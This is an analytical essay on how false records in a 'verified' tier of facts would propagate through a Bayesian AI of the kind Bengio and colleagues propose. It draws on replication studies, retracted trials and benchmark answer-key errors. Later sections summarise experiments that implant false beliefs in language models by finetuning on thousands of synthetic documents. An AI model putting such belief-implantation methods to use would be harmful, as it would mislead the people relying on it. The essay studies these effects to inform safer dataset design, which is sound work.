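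The archive took much longer to act in a case of fraud. In December 2009 the University of Alabama at Birmingham announced that it planned to retract 12 structures by its employee H. M. Krishna Murthy. According to a 2018 statement by wwPDB, the archive withdrew five of these between 2009 and 2016, as journals retracted the papers. It withdrew the other seven only in May 2018, after a US government office had found that Murthy's research was falsified or fabricated. AlphaFold's developers downloaded their copy of the archive 15 months later. A copy downloaded in 2017 would still have included those seven structures.

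The PDB records withdrawals about as well as any archive could. Each withdrawn entry has a date, a reason and, where one exists, a replacement. But the PDB relies on journals and official investigations to find that a structure is unsound, and these can take years. Since February 2008 it has required crystallographers to deposit their diffraction data so that others can check the structure against it. Such a check might not have revealed Chang's mistake, because the archive accepts processed values of |F|, and his program made the swap while calculating them.

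### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

Several projects have repeated large numbers of published studies. They most often count a replication as successful if its result is *statistically significant*, which usually means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect.

In a 2015 paper, the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the effects in the replications were about half as large on average. Another project, which ended in 2021, planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. It completed only 50, from 23 papers, largely because the papers left out details and some authors did not help. Of the 112 effects scored on five criteria, 46% met at least three. For originally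 positive findings, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications than in the original experiments.

*Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) covered experiments that used three common laboratory methods: a test of whether cells are alive, a test of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments. An independent committee accepted only 96 of the replications, which covered 47 experiments. Between 15% and 45% of these experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria is applied. The original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the replications. The original data also had 60% less scatter relative to the average, which suggests that published data are less variable than the data these methods ordinarily produce.

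The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme on the social and behavioural sciences funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. It counted a replication as successful if the result was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. About 40% of the replications found no significant effect, and about 10% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

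The effects were also smaller in the replications, where the median correlation was 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in another, so a typical finding accounted for about 6% of the variation in the original studies and about 1% in the replications.

The replication rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence that it replicated. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's margin of error. A real effect can fail this test if the original study overestimated it. The sample may also not be typical. The researchers had 1,500 eligible papers, started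 on 198 and finished 164, and feasibility partly determined which ones.

Some findings fail even when researchers reanalyze the original data. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* describes a SCORE study of 600 papers that checked whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same numbers. The New York Times (2026) reported that when the team had to write its own code, it got exactly the published results less than half the time. Not every mismatch is an error in the paper, since a short description of a method may allow several reasonable analyses. But because the data are the same, the instruments cannot have caused the difference.

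### How sound readings can support a false claim

A study can fail to replicate even if all its measurements were correct. Suppose a medicine has no effect on fever, and a team gives it to 20 children and a placebo to 20 others. By luck, more of the children who got the medicine were about to recover anyway, so their temperatures fall faster and the difference is statistically significant. A second team repeats the trial and finds no such difference. The temperatures recorded in both trials are right, and the first team's mistake was to generalise from 40 children to all children.

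The original claim may also be true even if the replication failed. The second trial could miss a real effect by chance, or the medicine might work in toddlers but not in teenagers. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original finding was about.

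Even if nobody cheats or makes a mistake, many published findings should turn out to be false, as John Ioannidis argued in a well-known 2005 paper. Two quantities matter besides the 5% threshold for significance. One is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. The other is a study's *power*, which is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. Then

share of positive findings that are true = (power × share true) / (power × share true + 0.05 × share false)

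Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Chance produces 45 false positives among the 900 false ones (5% of 900). The number of true positives depends on the power:

- With 80% power, the studies detect 80 of the true effects, and 80/(80 + 45) = 64% of positive findings are true.
- With 20% power, they detect only 20, and 20/(20 + 45) = 31% are true.

The 10% is an assumption, and nobody knows the real figure. It is surely higher for a late-stage drug trial than for a search through thousands of genes. The calculation also assumes that researchers fix their analysis in advance. If they try several analyses and report one that gives a positive result, the false-positive rate may rise to, say, 20%. There would then be 180 false positives, and only 31% of positive findings would be true even with 80% power.

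Large replications should succeed roughly two thirds of the time in the first bulleted case and a third of the time in the second. Tyner and colleagues' 49% falls between the two. The comparison is loose because their replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the size originally reported, but less if the real effect was smaller. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that were smaller than the original papers reported.

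### What retracted trials did to meta-analyses

Rather than rely on a single trial, doctors usually use *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues tested whether combining trials reduces the influence of bad ones. They found 847 reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations. From these they took 3,902 meta-analyses whose results they could recalculate exactly, and reran each without the retracted trials.

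The combined effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for instance from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. The effect gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and its size changed by more than half in 15.7%. About four in five meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance status. Those with only a few trials were the most likely to change.

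One review compared two drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of mature egg follicles that women developed. With all four trials included, the difference was −0.40, with a margin of error from −1.68 to 0.89, so the review found no clear difference. Removing the one retracted trial revealed a small difference of 0.20, with a margin from 0.17 to 0.23, because the results of the other three trials agreed closely.

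Some of these changes would have happened even without bad data, because removing any trial from a small meta-analysis can shift the result. Removing trials that were retracted for reasons such as ethics or authorship, with no reported data problem, changed significance in 16.0% of the meta-analyses that included them, compared with 15.7% for trials with data problems. The percentages therefore measure how much conclusions depended on retracted trials, not how often those conclusions were false.

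The errors also spread beyond the reviews. Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on 68 of the reviews whose conclusions had changed most. Of the 847 reviews, 38% came out after at least one of their trials had already been retracted. An ordinary citation doesn't show whether a paper has since been retracted, and the reviewers evidently had not checked.

### Could an AI admit only replicated measurements?

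Scientific claims fail far more often than measurement results or instrument readings. By the usual criterion, about half of the papers in the SCORE sample failed to replicate, while only 2% of the pairs of medical measurements in Bailey's data disagreed by more than five combined uncertainties. These figures measure different things, but the gap is wide. No comparable count exists for readings, which seem to fail mostly when someone invents or mislabels them, and paper mills do invent them.

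Bengio and colleagues mention "replicated experimental measurements" among the material that could count as fact, and requiring replication would make the accepted findings more likely to be true. In the example with 80% power, 125 of the 1,000 hypotheses produced a positive finding. If scientists test all 125 again in the same way, 64 of the 80 true findings pass and so do about 2 of the 45 false ones. The share of positive findings that are true rises from 64% to 97%. With 20% power, it rises from 31% to only 64%.

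But as a rule for admitting facts, this is too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. It would exclude 16 of the 80 true findings that had passed the first test, along with every finding that nobody has tried to repeat. SCORE needed hundreds of researchers to complete replications of 164 papers. Software might one day help with the sorting, but the AI predictions that the SCORE team evaluated were far from perfect, though better than chance. Someone would also have to choose a definition of "replicated", and the pass rate ranges from 29% to 75% across Tyner and colleagues' 13 criteria. Even on the optimistic assumptions, 3% of the admitted findings would be false, and nothing would distinguish them from the rest.

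Repeating a measurement also does little to correct systematic error unless the instruments, software and people change. Chang's laboratory determined the structure of MsbA three times and that of EmrE twice, in papers published over four years. Jeffrey found that the earlier structures had influenced how the group interpreted the later data, so counting the results that agreed would have wrongly suggested that the first structure had been replicated.

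## How does a false fact spread through a model that cannot doubt it?

Yoshua Bengio expects a small percentage of false records in the verified tier to make little difference. A simple calculation shows when he is right. The database with the swapped samples lists a toxic compound as harmless. Suppose engineers have tagged the whole database as fact, and let F be the false statement "this compound is harmless".

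### Why probability 1 is permanent

Once F has probability 1, "not F" has probability 0. Let E be any further evidence with a probability above zero. Then

P(not F | E) = P(not F and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

because "not F and E" cannot be more probable than "not F" alone. P(F | E) is therefore still 1. E could be a hundred poisoned patients, and the answer would be the same.

Statisticians have long advised against this kind of certainty. Dennis Lindley named the advice *Cromwell's rule*, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule is to give a prior of 0 or 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. Lindley's example was the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. Suppose someone gives it a probability of one in a million, and astronauts then return with samples that are a billion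 times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. The odds become about 1,000 to 1 in favor. If the prior had been zero, the samples would not have changed it, because zero times a billion is still zero.

Even if the Scientist AI's prior obeys Cromwell's rule, the model can become unable to revise its belief in F. The prior might give F a probability of 0.5, but conditioning on the record raises it to 1. That posterior is the prior for any later evidence, so later evidence cannot change it, just as if the original prior had been 1.

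### What happens to an honest source

Two toxicologists have written about the compound. Ana correctly reported that it is toxic, and Ben reported that it is harmless. Both reports are in the dataset as communication acts. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of sources are reliable, meaning they are right 95% of the time, and that the other 20% are right half the time. This set-up softens the model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002), where an instrument is either always right or no better than a randomizer.

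If F is certain, Ana was wrong. A reliable source is wrong with probability 0.05 and an unreliable one with probability 0.50, so the probability that Ana is reliable becomes

(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.04 / 0.14 = 0.29

It was 0.80 before.

Ana has also reported that a certain food dye causes rashes. Call this claim G. It has nothing to do with the compound, and its prior is 0.5, so its probability after Ana's report is simply the probability that Ana is right:

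- without the false record: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86
- with the false record: 0.29 × 0.95 + 0.71 × 0.50 = 0.63

Ben's mistake about the compound raises the probability that Ben is reliable from 0.80 to 0.76/0.86, or 0.88, and anything else Ben says on an even question now gets a probability of 0.90. If Ben denies that the dye causes rashes, the probability of G falls to 0.16. Ana and Ben would have cancelled out and left it at 0.5 without the false record, but now it would take five sources in Ana's position supporting G to outweigh Ben.

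People reason in a similar way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 416 people to rate pairs of claims by the same source. In one pair, a sports reporter predicted the result of a horse race and later said which of two yachts would win a regatta. When the first claim in a pair was surprising, people found the unrelated second claim less convincing, by about 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale, even though nobody had told them that the first claim was false.

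In the example with Ana, a source can at worst count as a coin toss, which leaves G at its prior of 0.5. Collins and colleagues also discuss a model in which a source can be worse than chance, so that its word counts as evidence for the opposite, and they found some evidence that people treat sources this way. Suppose that half of the unreliable sources are of this kind and are right only 5% of the time. The false record then lowers G from 0.82 to 0.37, so Ana's true report about the dye becomes evidence that the dye is safe.

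Judging sources by whether they agree with one's beliefs can backfire even when none of those beliefs is certain. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes simulations in which some agents adjusted their trust in a source this way and others kept their trust fixed. When the source was right much more often than chance, the agents that adjusted their trust ended up with slightly less accurate beliefs than the others.

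### Ten honest sources and an invented explanation

Suppose nine more toxicologists test the compound independently and all find it toxic. Most people would then recheck the database, but in the model F stays at 1, and the value for each of the ten toxicologists drops to 0.29 in turn.

But the chance of ten independent sources all being wrong is 0.14¹⁰, or about 3 in a billion, so any explanation that makes their agreement less surprising gains a great deal. Say that the model starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion that all ten copied a single report. If they did, only one source had to be wrong, which has a probability of 0.14. The odds that they copied are

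(1 / 1,000,000) × 0.14 / 0.14¹⁰ ≈ 48

The model now assigns a 98% probability that they copied, although nobody did. It will therefore give their agreement on other subjects little more weight than a single opinion.

Physicists also looked for new explanations when the muon measurement contradicted the accepted radius of the proton, but they could give up the accepted value, and eventually did.

### The South Pole's ozone record

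In June 1984 NASA scientists processed satellite data from the previous October and found very little ozone over Antarctica. They suspected a fault in the instrument, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the data with what they called "ground truth", the published record of a South Pole station they had long trusted for checking satellites. The station's values were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's.

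The satellite was right. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the station's values were wrong, presumably because of an operator's error, and that a later paper retracted them. In October 1984 the station sent NASA new data, which matched the satellite, but the wrong values had already delayed the team by a few months. The team submitted its results to a conference that December, but a British group was the first to publish in a major journal, in May 1985.

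If the model had assigned probability 1 to the 1983 station values, the new data would not have corrected the error. The model would have had to infer that the ozone was normal in October 1983 and half gone by October 1984, and that the satellite was badly wrong in 1983 and accurate in 1984. It would also have had to treat the British measurements as faulty, because they showed a decline over many years.

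### What follows from the false fact

The false record also affects questions that no source has discussed. If F logically implies another statement H, then H gets probability 1 too, because

P(H | F) = P(H and F) / P(F) = P(F) / P(F) = 1

If the record states that the compound is harmless to people, the model also assigns probability 1 to the claim that it is harmless to children. Bengio and colleagues say the posterior of such deductive consequences may be exactly 0 or 1.

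A false record can also lead the model to the wrong cause. Suppose that people living near a factory fall ill, and that without the false record the model would give a 70% probability to the compound as the cause, 25% to an infection and 5% to something else. The record rules out the compound, so the probability of an infection rises to 25/30, or 83%. Doctors who relied on this answer would look for an infection while their patients kept drinking water that contained the compound.

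Bengio and colleagues see this wide influence as a strength of facts. They argue that a fact such as "compound C has property P" can explain what many people say in many contexts, and that "fixing one propagates consistency pressure across the entire dataset". This is a good reason to expect the model to reason about the world and not just about what people say. But any statement the model treats as fixed exerts the same pressure, including a false one recorded because somebody swapped two samples.

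### Scattered errors and shared ones

One clash with the verified tier does little harm to a source that has often agreed with it. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and each clash multiplies them by 0.05/0.50, or 0.1. If Ana's reports have already matched five verified records, her reliability depends on the number of clashes as follows:

| Clashes with false records | Probability that Ana is reliable |
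|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 9% |

Over many comparisons, a source's odds rise if it agrees with more than about 78% of the records. If a share e of the records is false, a reliable source agrees with 0.95 − 0.9e of them, which stays above 78% as long as e is below about 19%. So Bengio's expectation holds up well in this example when the errors are few and scattered. The model remains certain of F, but reliable sources keep most of their credibility.

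The result changes if the errors have a common cause, and Rob Wiblin's proviso about systematic bias matters more than the percentage of false records. Suppose a laboratory filled its part of the database using one badly calibrated instrument. The false records might make up only 1% of the verified tier but nearly all of its records on Ana's specialty. Ana then disagrees with these records, while a colleague who used the same faulty instrument agrees with them. After three such records, Ana has fallen from 80% to 0.4%, and the colleague has risen from 80% to 96%.

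Calibration can also spread an error to new instruments. Bovens and Hartmann give the example of archaeologists who test a dating technique on artifacts with dates chiselled into them. The simplest version of their calculation gives the chiselled dates probability 1, though they note that one could use a lower figure. A lower figure would be wise, because in their model a reliable instrument never errs. If the mason carved the wrong date and the calculation gave it probability 1, a perfect technique would fail the test, and its probability of being reliable would drop to exactly zero and stay there however many later tests it passed.

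Their model also assumes that instruments are independent: given the true value, one instrument's reading doesn't help predict another's. Two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty standard violate this assumption. If the model doesn't account for the shared standard, it will treat the thermometers' agreement as confirmation.

### Two facts that cannot both be true

Suppose that Raymond Birge's 1929 and 1941 values for the speed of light both enter the verified tier as ranges, so that one record puts the speed in 1929 at 299,792 km/s or more and the other puts the speed in 1941 at 299,780 km/s or less. Both can be true only if light slowed down. If the prior allows for this at all, even at one in a billion, then

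P(light slowed | both records) = P(both records) / P(both records) = 1

and the model is certain of it.

If the prior rules out any change in the speed of light, the whole dataset D has probability zero, and the posterior is undefined. For any statement A, the rule that defines conditional probability is

P(A and D) = P(A | D) × P(D)

If the model's records D together have probability zero, both sides of P(A | D) P(D) = P(A and D) are zero whatever the value of P(A | D), so the equation leaves that value undefined. This holds for every claim A, because the model conditions on all its records together. For example, two conflicting values for the speed of light would leave the model with no defined probability that aspirin relieves headaches.

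Mathematicians can extend the definition to some conditions with probability zero, but only by adding choices of their own. Myrvold (2014), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, gives the example of a point picked at random on a globe. If the point lies on the Greenwich meridian, the set-up does not determine how likely it is to be closer to the equator than to a pole. The probability could be argued to be 1/2, because half of the meridian's length is closer to the equator, or about 71%, because that share of the globe's surface is closer to the equator and every point lies on some meridian. Myrvold concludes that such probabilities are mostly "more trouble than they are worth".

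If D is a contradiction, no probability function can be conditional on it, because it would have to give D probability 1 and every probability function gives a contradiction probability 0. This is a worse problem than in the globe example, where the point could have landed on the meridian.

A trained network would still produce numbers, since training would push it towards both records at once. But Bengio and colleagues require a training objective whose only minimum is the posterior, and a single pair of contradictory records leaves no posterior, so their theory would no longer define what the numbers mean. Such conflicts would not be rare if measurement results entered the tier as ranges. Suppose engineers recorded each medical measurement in Bailey's data as the statement that the true value lies within two standard uncertainties of the measured one. Between 2% and 18% of the pairs would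 then contradict each other.

### What limits the spread

Many false facts would do little harm because they are connected to few other facts. If a record gives the wrong birthday for an obscure person, hardly anything follows from it, and there may be no conflicting source for the model to distrust, so the error doesn't spread. A toxicity result or a physical constant is connected to far more facts.

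The wording of the record can prevent the problem. If the database had stated only that the instrument displayed a certain number for the sample labelled with the compound's name, the record would be true even though somebody had swapped the samples. Ana's report would not contradict it, and the model could consider a swap as one explanation. Similarly, "the station reported a normal ozone value for October 1983" was always true.

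A false fact also tends to make other records look improbable, which can serve as a warning. The language-model training loss, −log P, measures this. If F is certain, each toxicologist who denies it adds −log 0.14, or 1.97, to the loss. If "not F" were certain, each would add only 0.15. With ten toxicologists the totals are 19.7 and 1.5, an obvious gap. But someone has to calculate these totals separately, because the Scientist AI's own training loss measures how far the Predictor is from the posterior, and that loss can reach zero even when the records fit together badly.

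Invented explanations weaken the warning signal. Once the model infers that the ten toxicologists copied one another, an eleventh who agrees with them adds only about 0.02 to the signal. It therefore levels off just as the evidence against F becomes overwhelming.

A poor fit also doesn't show which record is wrong. NASA's software had a data-quality check of the kind that Bengio and colleagues suggest, which flagged total ozone values far outside an expected range of 200 to 650 Dobson units (the standard unit for ozone in a column of air). According to Bhartia and McPeters, the software therefore rejected much of the Antarctic data for September and October 1983, which was the evidence for the ozone hole, whereas the wrong values from the South Pole looked normal.

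A reasoner can respond to a poor fit by questioning its assumptions. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a 2012 model by Ortoleva in which an agent follows Bayes' rule after events it anticipated but reconsiders its prior after a sufficiently unlikely one. In the paper's own model, the agent always follows Bayes' rule but allows from the start that the information it receives may be wrong. A reasoner that conditions strictly on F can neither reconsider its prior in this way nor allow that F may be wrong.

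### Why confidence intervals and abstention miss the error

Bengio and colleagues define caution by comparing the Predictor with the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. The posterior for F is 1, so a Predictor that gives F a probability of 0.999 passes and one that gives it 0.04 fails, even though 0.04 is much closer to the truth.

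The confidence intervals have the same limitation. They account only for the Predictor's error in estimating the posterior, which shrinks with more computation. An interval from 0.99 to 1 for F would correctly describe the posterior even though the compound is toxic.

Abstention can even make matters worse for the surrounding claims. Suppose the system answers only when a probability is above 0.85 or below 0.15, and otherwise returns "unknown". Without the false record, Ana's claim about the dye would have passed at 0.86. With it, her claim is at 0.63 and the system abstains, while an unrelated claim of Ben's passes at 0.90, even though Ben is the toxicologist the system should be cautious about.

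### The same arithmetic with a true record

Now suppose nobody swapped the samples and the compound really is harmless, but thousands of people online repeat a rumor that it causes cancer. If the model gave F a probability of 99% and mistook the posts for independent reports from sources like Ana, each post would multiply the odds of F by 0.14/0.86. Three posts would lower the probability of F to 30%. If the model gave F a probability of 1, no number of posts would change it.

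The model also correctly lowers each person who posted to 0.29, so the next rumor they spread counts for less. This is much the same protection that Bengio and colleagues want against poisoned data. It helps when a true measurement contradicts a popular belief, especially if the model is bad at telling copies from independent reports. But the model does the same calculation for the people spreading the rumor as it did for Ana.

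## Do trained language models absorb errors from trusted sources?

The calculations about Ana and Ben describe an ideal reasoner, and a trained network only approximates one. The network might resist a false record better than the ideal reasoner does, because the rest of its training data contradicts the record. Or it might do worse and absorb falsehoods that nobody had marked as fact. No one has reported experiments on a Predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues describe, so the evidence comes from ordinary language models.

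### Teaching a model to trust a random string

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that a language model can learn which sources to rely on, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights already trained on general text, and a database of 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote short definitions linking the alias to the person. Each definition began with one of two random six-character strings, one of which stood for a reliable source and the other for an unreliable one. The model could learn which was which only from the training data.

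The first of two training stages used definitions of aliases and, in separate documents, question-answer pairs about those aliases. When the reliable string introduced "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" matched her (for example, "xyz" was a queen). When the unreliable string introduced "abc" as Socrates, the answers about "abc" never matched him. The second stage used only definitions of new aliases, with no question-answer pairs to show which definitions were correct.

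When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered slightly better for those introduced with the reliable string, a difference that persisted over 20 runs. The second stage did not reward this difference, and the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage had changed what the model learned from definitions of the same form.

The researchers also tried a third string that was new to the model. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from this new string than with those from the reliable one. They could not explain this. The first stage may have taught the model to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one, though when they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable string.

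### When the trusted string introduces a falsehood

In a further experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the reliable string wrong some of the time and the unreliable string right equally often. When each was right half the time, the model ignored the strings and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the reliable string was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its *false* definitions more than the other string's *true* ones.

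An ideal reasoner would have done the opposite. For each alias, the training data included five answers, and they contradicted the false definitions. Suppose that each answer is five times as likely under the correct definition as under an incorrect one, and treat the answers as independent (the factor of five is invented). The odds of a definition are then

- false definition, trusted string: (0.95 / 0.05) × (1/5)⁵ = 19 / 3,125, a probability of about 0.6%
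- true definition, distrusted string: (0.05 / 0.95) × 5⁵ = 3,125 / 19, a probability of about 99.4%

The model ranked the two in the opposite order. It gave the source's general record more weight, relative to the evidence about the particular case, than the probabilities justify. This only compares two groups, so it doesn't show that the model accepted most of the false definitions.

The strings had a larger effect when they were more reliable. This matters for a verified tier because engineers would presumably want it to be right much more than 95% of the time. If the trend continues, a model will absorb the tier's remaining errors more readily as the tier becomes more accurate.

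The model may also lose track of where a statement came from. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect which string had introduced the alias, using Pythia's internal activations while it answered questions. The classifier failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the string, so the result depends on how the records are written. The failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that the string affected how the model stored the statement and that the model did not look the string up again when answering. If so, someone who later discovers that a source was bad can't rely on the model to discount what it learned from that source.

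### Twenty-four false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether a language model reasons with a false statement it has learned or only repeats it. They implanted 24 false facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

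One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers tested how deeply the model held such beliefs in three ways:

- **Generality.** They asked for things that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.
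- **Internal representation.** They trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then applied them to the implanted facts.

On the first two tests, the models used most of the implanted falsehoods in practical tasks and often defended them in debate with supporting details from the training documents. More reasoning didn't correct the falsehoods. One model reasoned through the cake question, wrote that 350 °F was common advice, and still answered 450 °F. On the third test, the standard classifiers mostly labelled the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. A stricter classifier, trained on a smaller model to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths, picked out most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

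A false belief could affect a model's answers to questions on other topics. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Gravity actually weakens with the square of the distance. If it weakened with the cube, a slight disturbance would send an orbiting planet spiralling inwards or outwards, so the connection is sensible.

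But the model's belief in the inverse-cube law was also fragile. The model used the law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when shown a text stating it and asked what was wrong. Models were generally more likely to give up blatant falsehoods when challenged, presumably because these contradict so much of what they learned in pretraining. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the finetuned model would hold it, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of the tests.

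This is a problem for measurements, because wrong ones rarely look absurd. They are more like the cake temperature than the law of gravity. An inverse-cube law contradicts every textbook, but Millikan's value for the electron's charge was off by 0.6% and looked reasonable. A toxicity reading from a swapped sample is a normal reading for some other compound.

### Why famous names made no difference

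Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the apparent credibility of a document matters. They rewrote the documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to no identifiable source. The model absorbed the false claims about equally in every case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the model's belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with one another and stated the false claim directly.

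Differences in the training data may explain why this result appears to contradict the experiment with random strings. Pythia was trained on many examples in which the string predicted whether a definition would help it answer questions. Llama's finetuning documents all supported the same false fact, regardless of whose name was on them, so using the name would not have helped it predict anything. A famous name may also have had little additional effect when 40,000 documents already agreed.

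A model probably learns to trust a mark when the mark is repeatedly informative in its training data, and prestige alone is a poor substitute. The verified tier's tag would resemble the random string much more than the famous name, because it would appear on every record in the tier, in a fixed format, and those records would nearly always be true.

### Labels that say a claim is false

The Scientist AI relies on a second kind of label as well, the one that marks a record as a communication act. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, tested a stronger warning than "someone claimed this". They finetuned models on documents that flagged false claims as false. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. With the same kind of training but no flags, it rose to 92.4%. The flags therefore prevented only about 4% of the increase:

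(92.4 − 88.6) / (92.4 − 2.5) = 0.04

A likely reason is that debunking a claim requires stating it, often in detail. Training on the text makes those words more probable, and the warning is just a few more words to predict. If an outright denial has so little effect, attributing the claim to someone without denying it is unlikely to have more in ordinary finetuning.

The results on wording support the same conclusion. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random strings with "is" and "is not". The model learned more from the "is" statements when asked for the name behind an alias, but not when asked about the person's attributes, such as country of residence. After reading that "qwe" is not Marie Curie, the model was apparently about as likely to give Curie's attributes for "qwe" as after reading that it is. Their main effect also appeared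 when the definitions attributed the claim to other texts, as in "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

Corrections after training had mixed success. Telling Llama that it had learned something false only slightly reduced its belief in most of the implanted facts, and asking it to find the errors in a text worked mainly for the blatant ones. (Methods for removing a fact from the weights are a separate matter.)

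The approach that did reduce uptake was to show Pythia repeatedly that the unreliable string's definitions didn't fit the answers. Even then, the model absorbed some of the false information. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition from that string than on aliases with no definition.

This suggests that, for communication acts, putting a standard phrase in front of each claim won't be enough. The dataset would also need many cases in which the model can learn whether a claim was true, covering sources of every quality. Such cases are plentiful in some fields but rare in others, such as history, where the model would have to generalize from other fields.

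### An exam with errors in the answer key

AI developers already treat large collections of scientific answers as verified fact when they test models. A prominent example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), states that each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

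In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. It found that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with published research. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Only a handful of oganesson atoms have ever existed, and theorists predict that it would be a solid. Another question asked how long a pharmacist may keep a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The listed answer was one hour, but the auditors and an independent expert read the relevant standard as requiring immediate use.

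In the organisers' own checks, reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25%, close to the audit's, if a question is flagged whenever at least one expert dissents. Some of these disagreements are between experts and don't reflect errors in the answer key, but a procedure that treats the key as correct can't allow for either.

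*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely examined physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about how metal fails under repeated stress, required the solver to assume a maximum number of cycles. The answer key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model could reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

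The organisers' selection method made such errors more common. They wanted questions that the best models of the time could not answer, so they kept those on which the models' answers did not match the key. A question with a wrong key passes this filter almost automatically. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, they would account for 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%. Human reviewers then had to find them, but the instructions did not require reviewers to verify a question's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes.

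The same thing could happen to a verified tier if engineers favoured records that the model predicts poorly. This would be tempting because the model seems to learn the most from such records, but they are also more likely than others to be wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam with experts and AI models. They approved 668 questions as they stood, corrected and approved another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the questions they didn't approve as they stood had problems other than a wrong answer, such as ambiguous wording. Still, many correct answers had been marked wrong under the original key, and the eight models they tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam. On the questions where the original question or answer had been wrong, the models scored 30 to 40 points higher.

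### Training on wrong answers

Errors in an answer key distort a model's test scores, and they can also change the model itself if the key is used for training. Developers now use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* to train models to reason. The model answers a question several times, and a program called the checker scores each final answer 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

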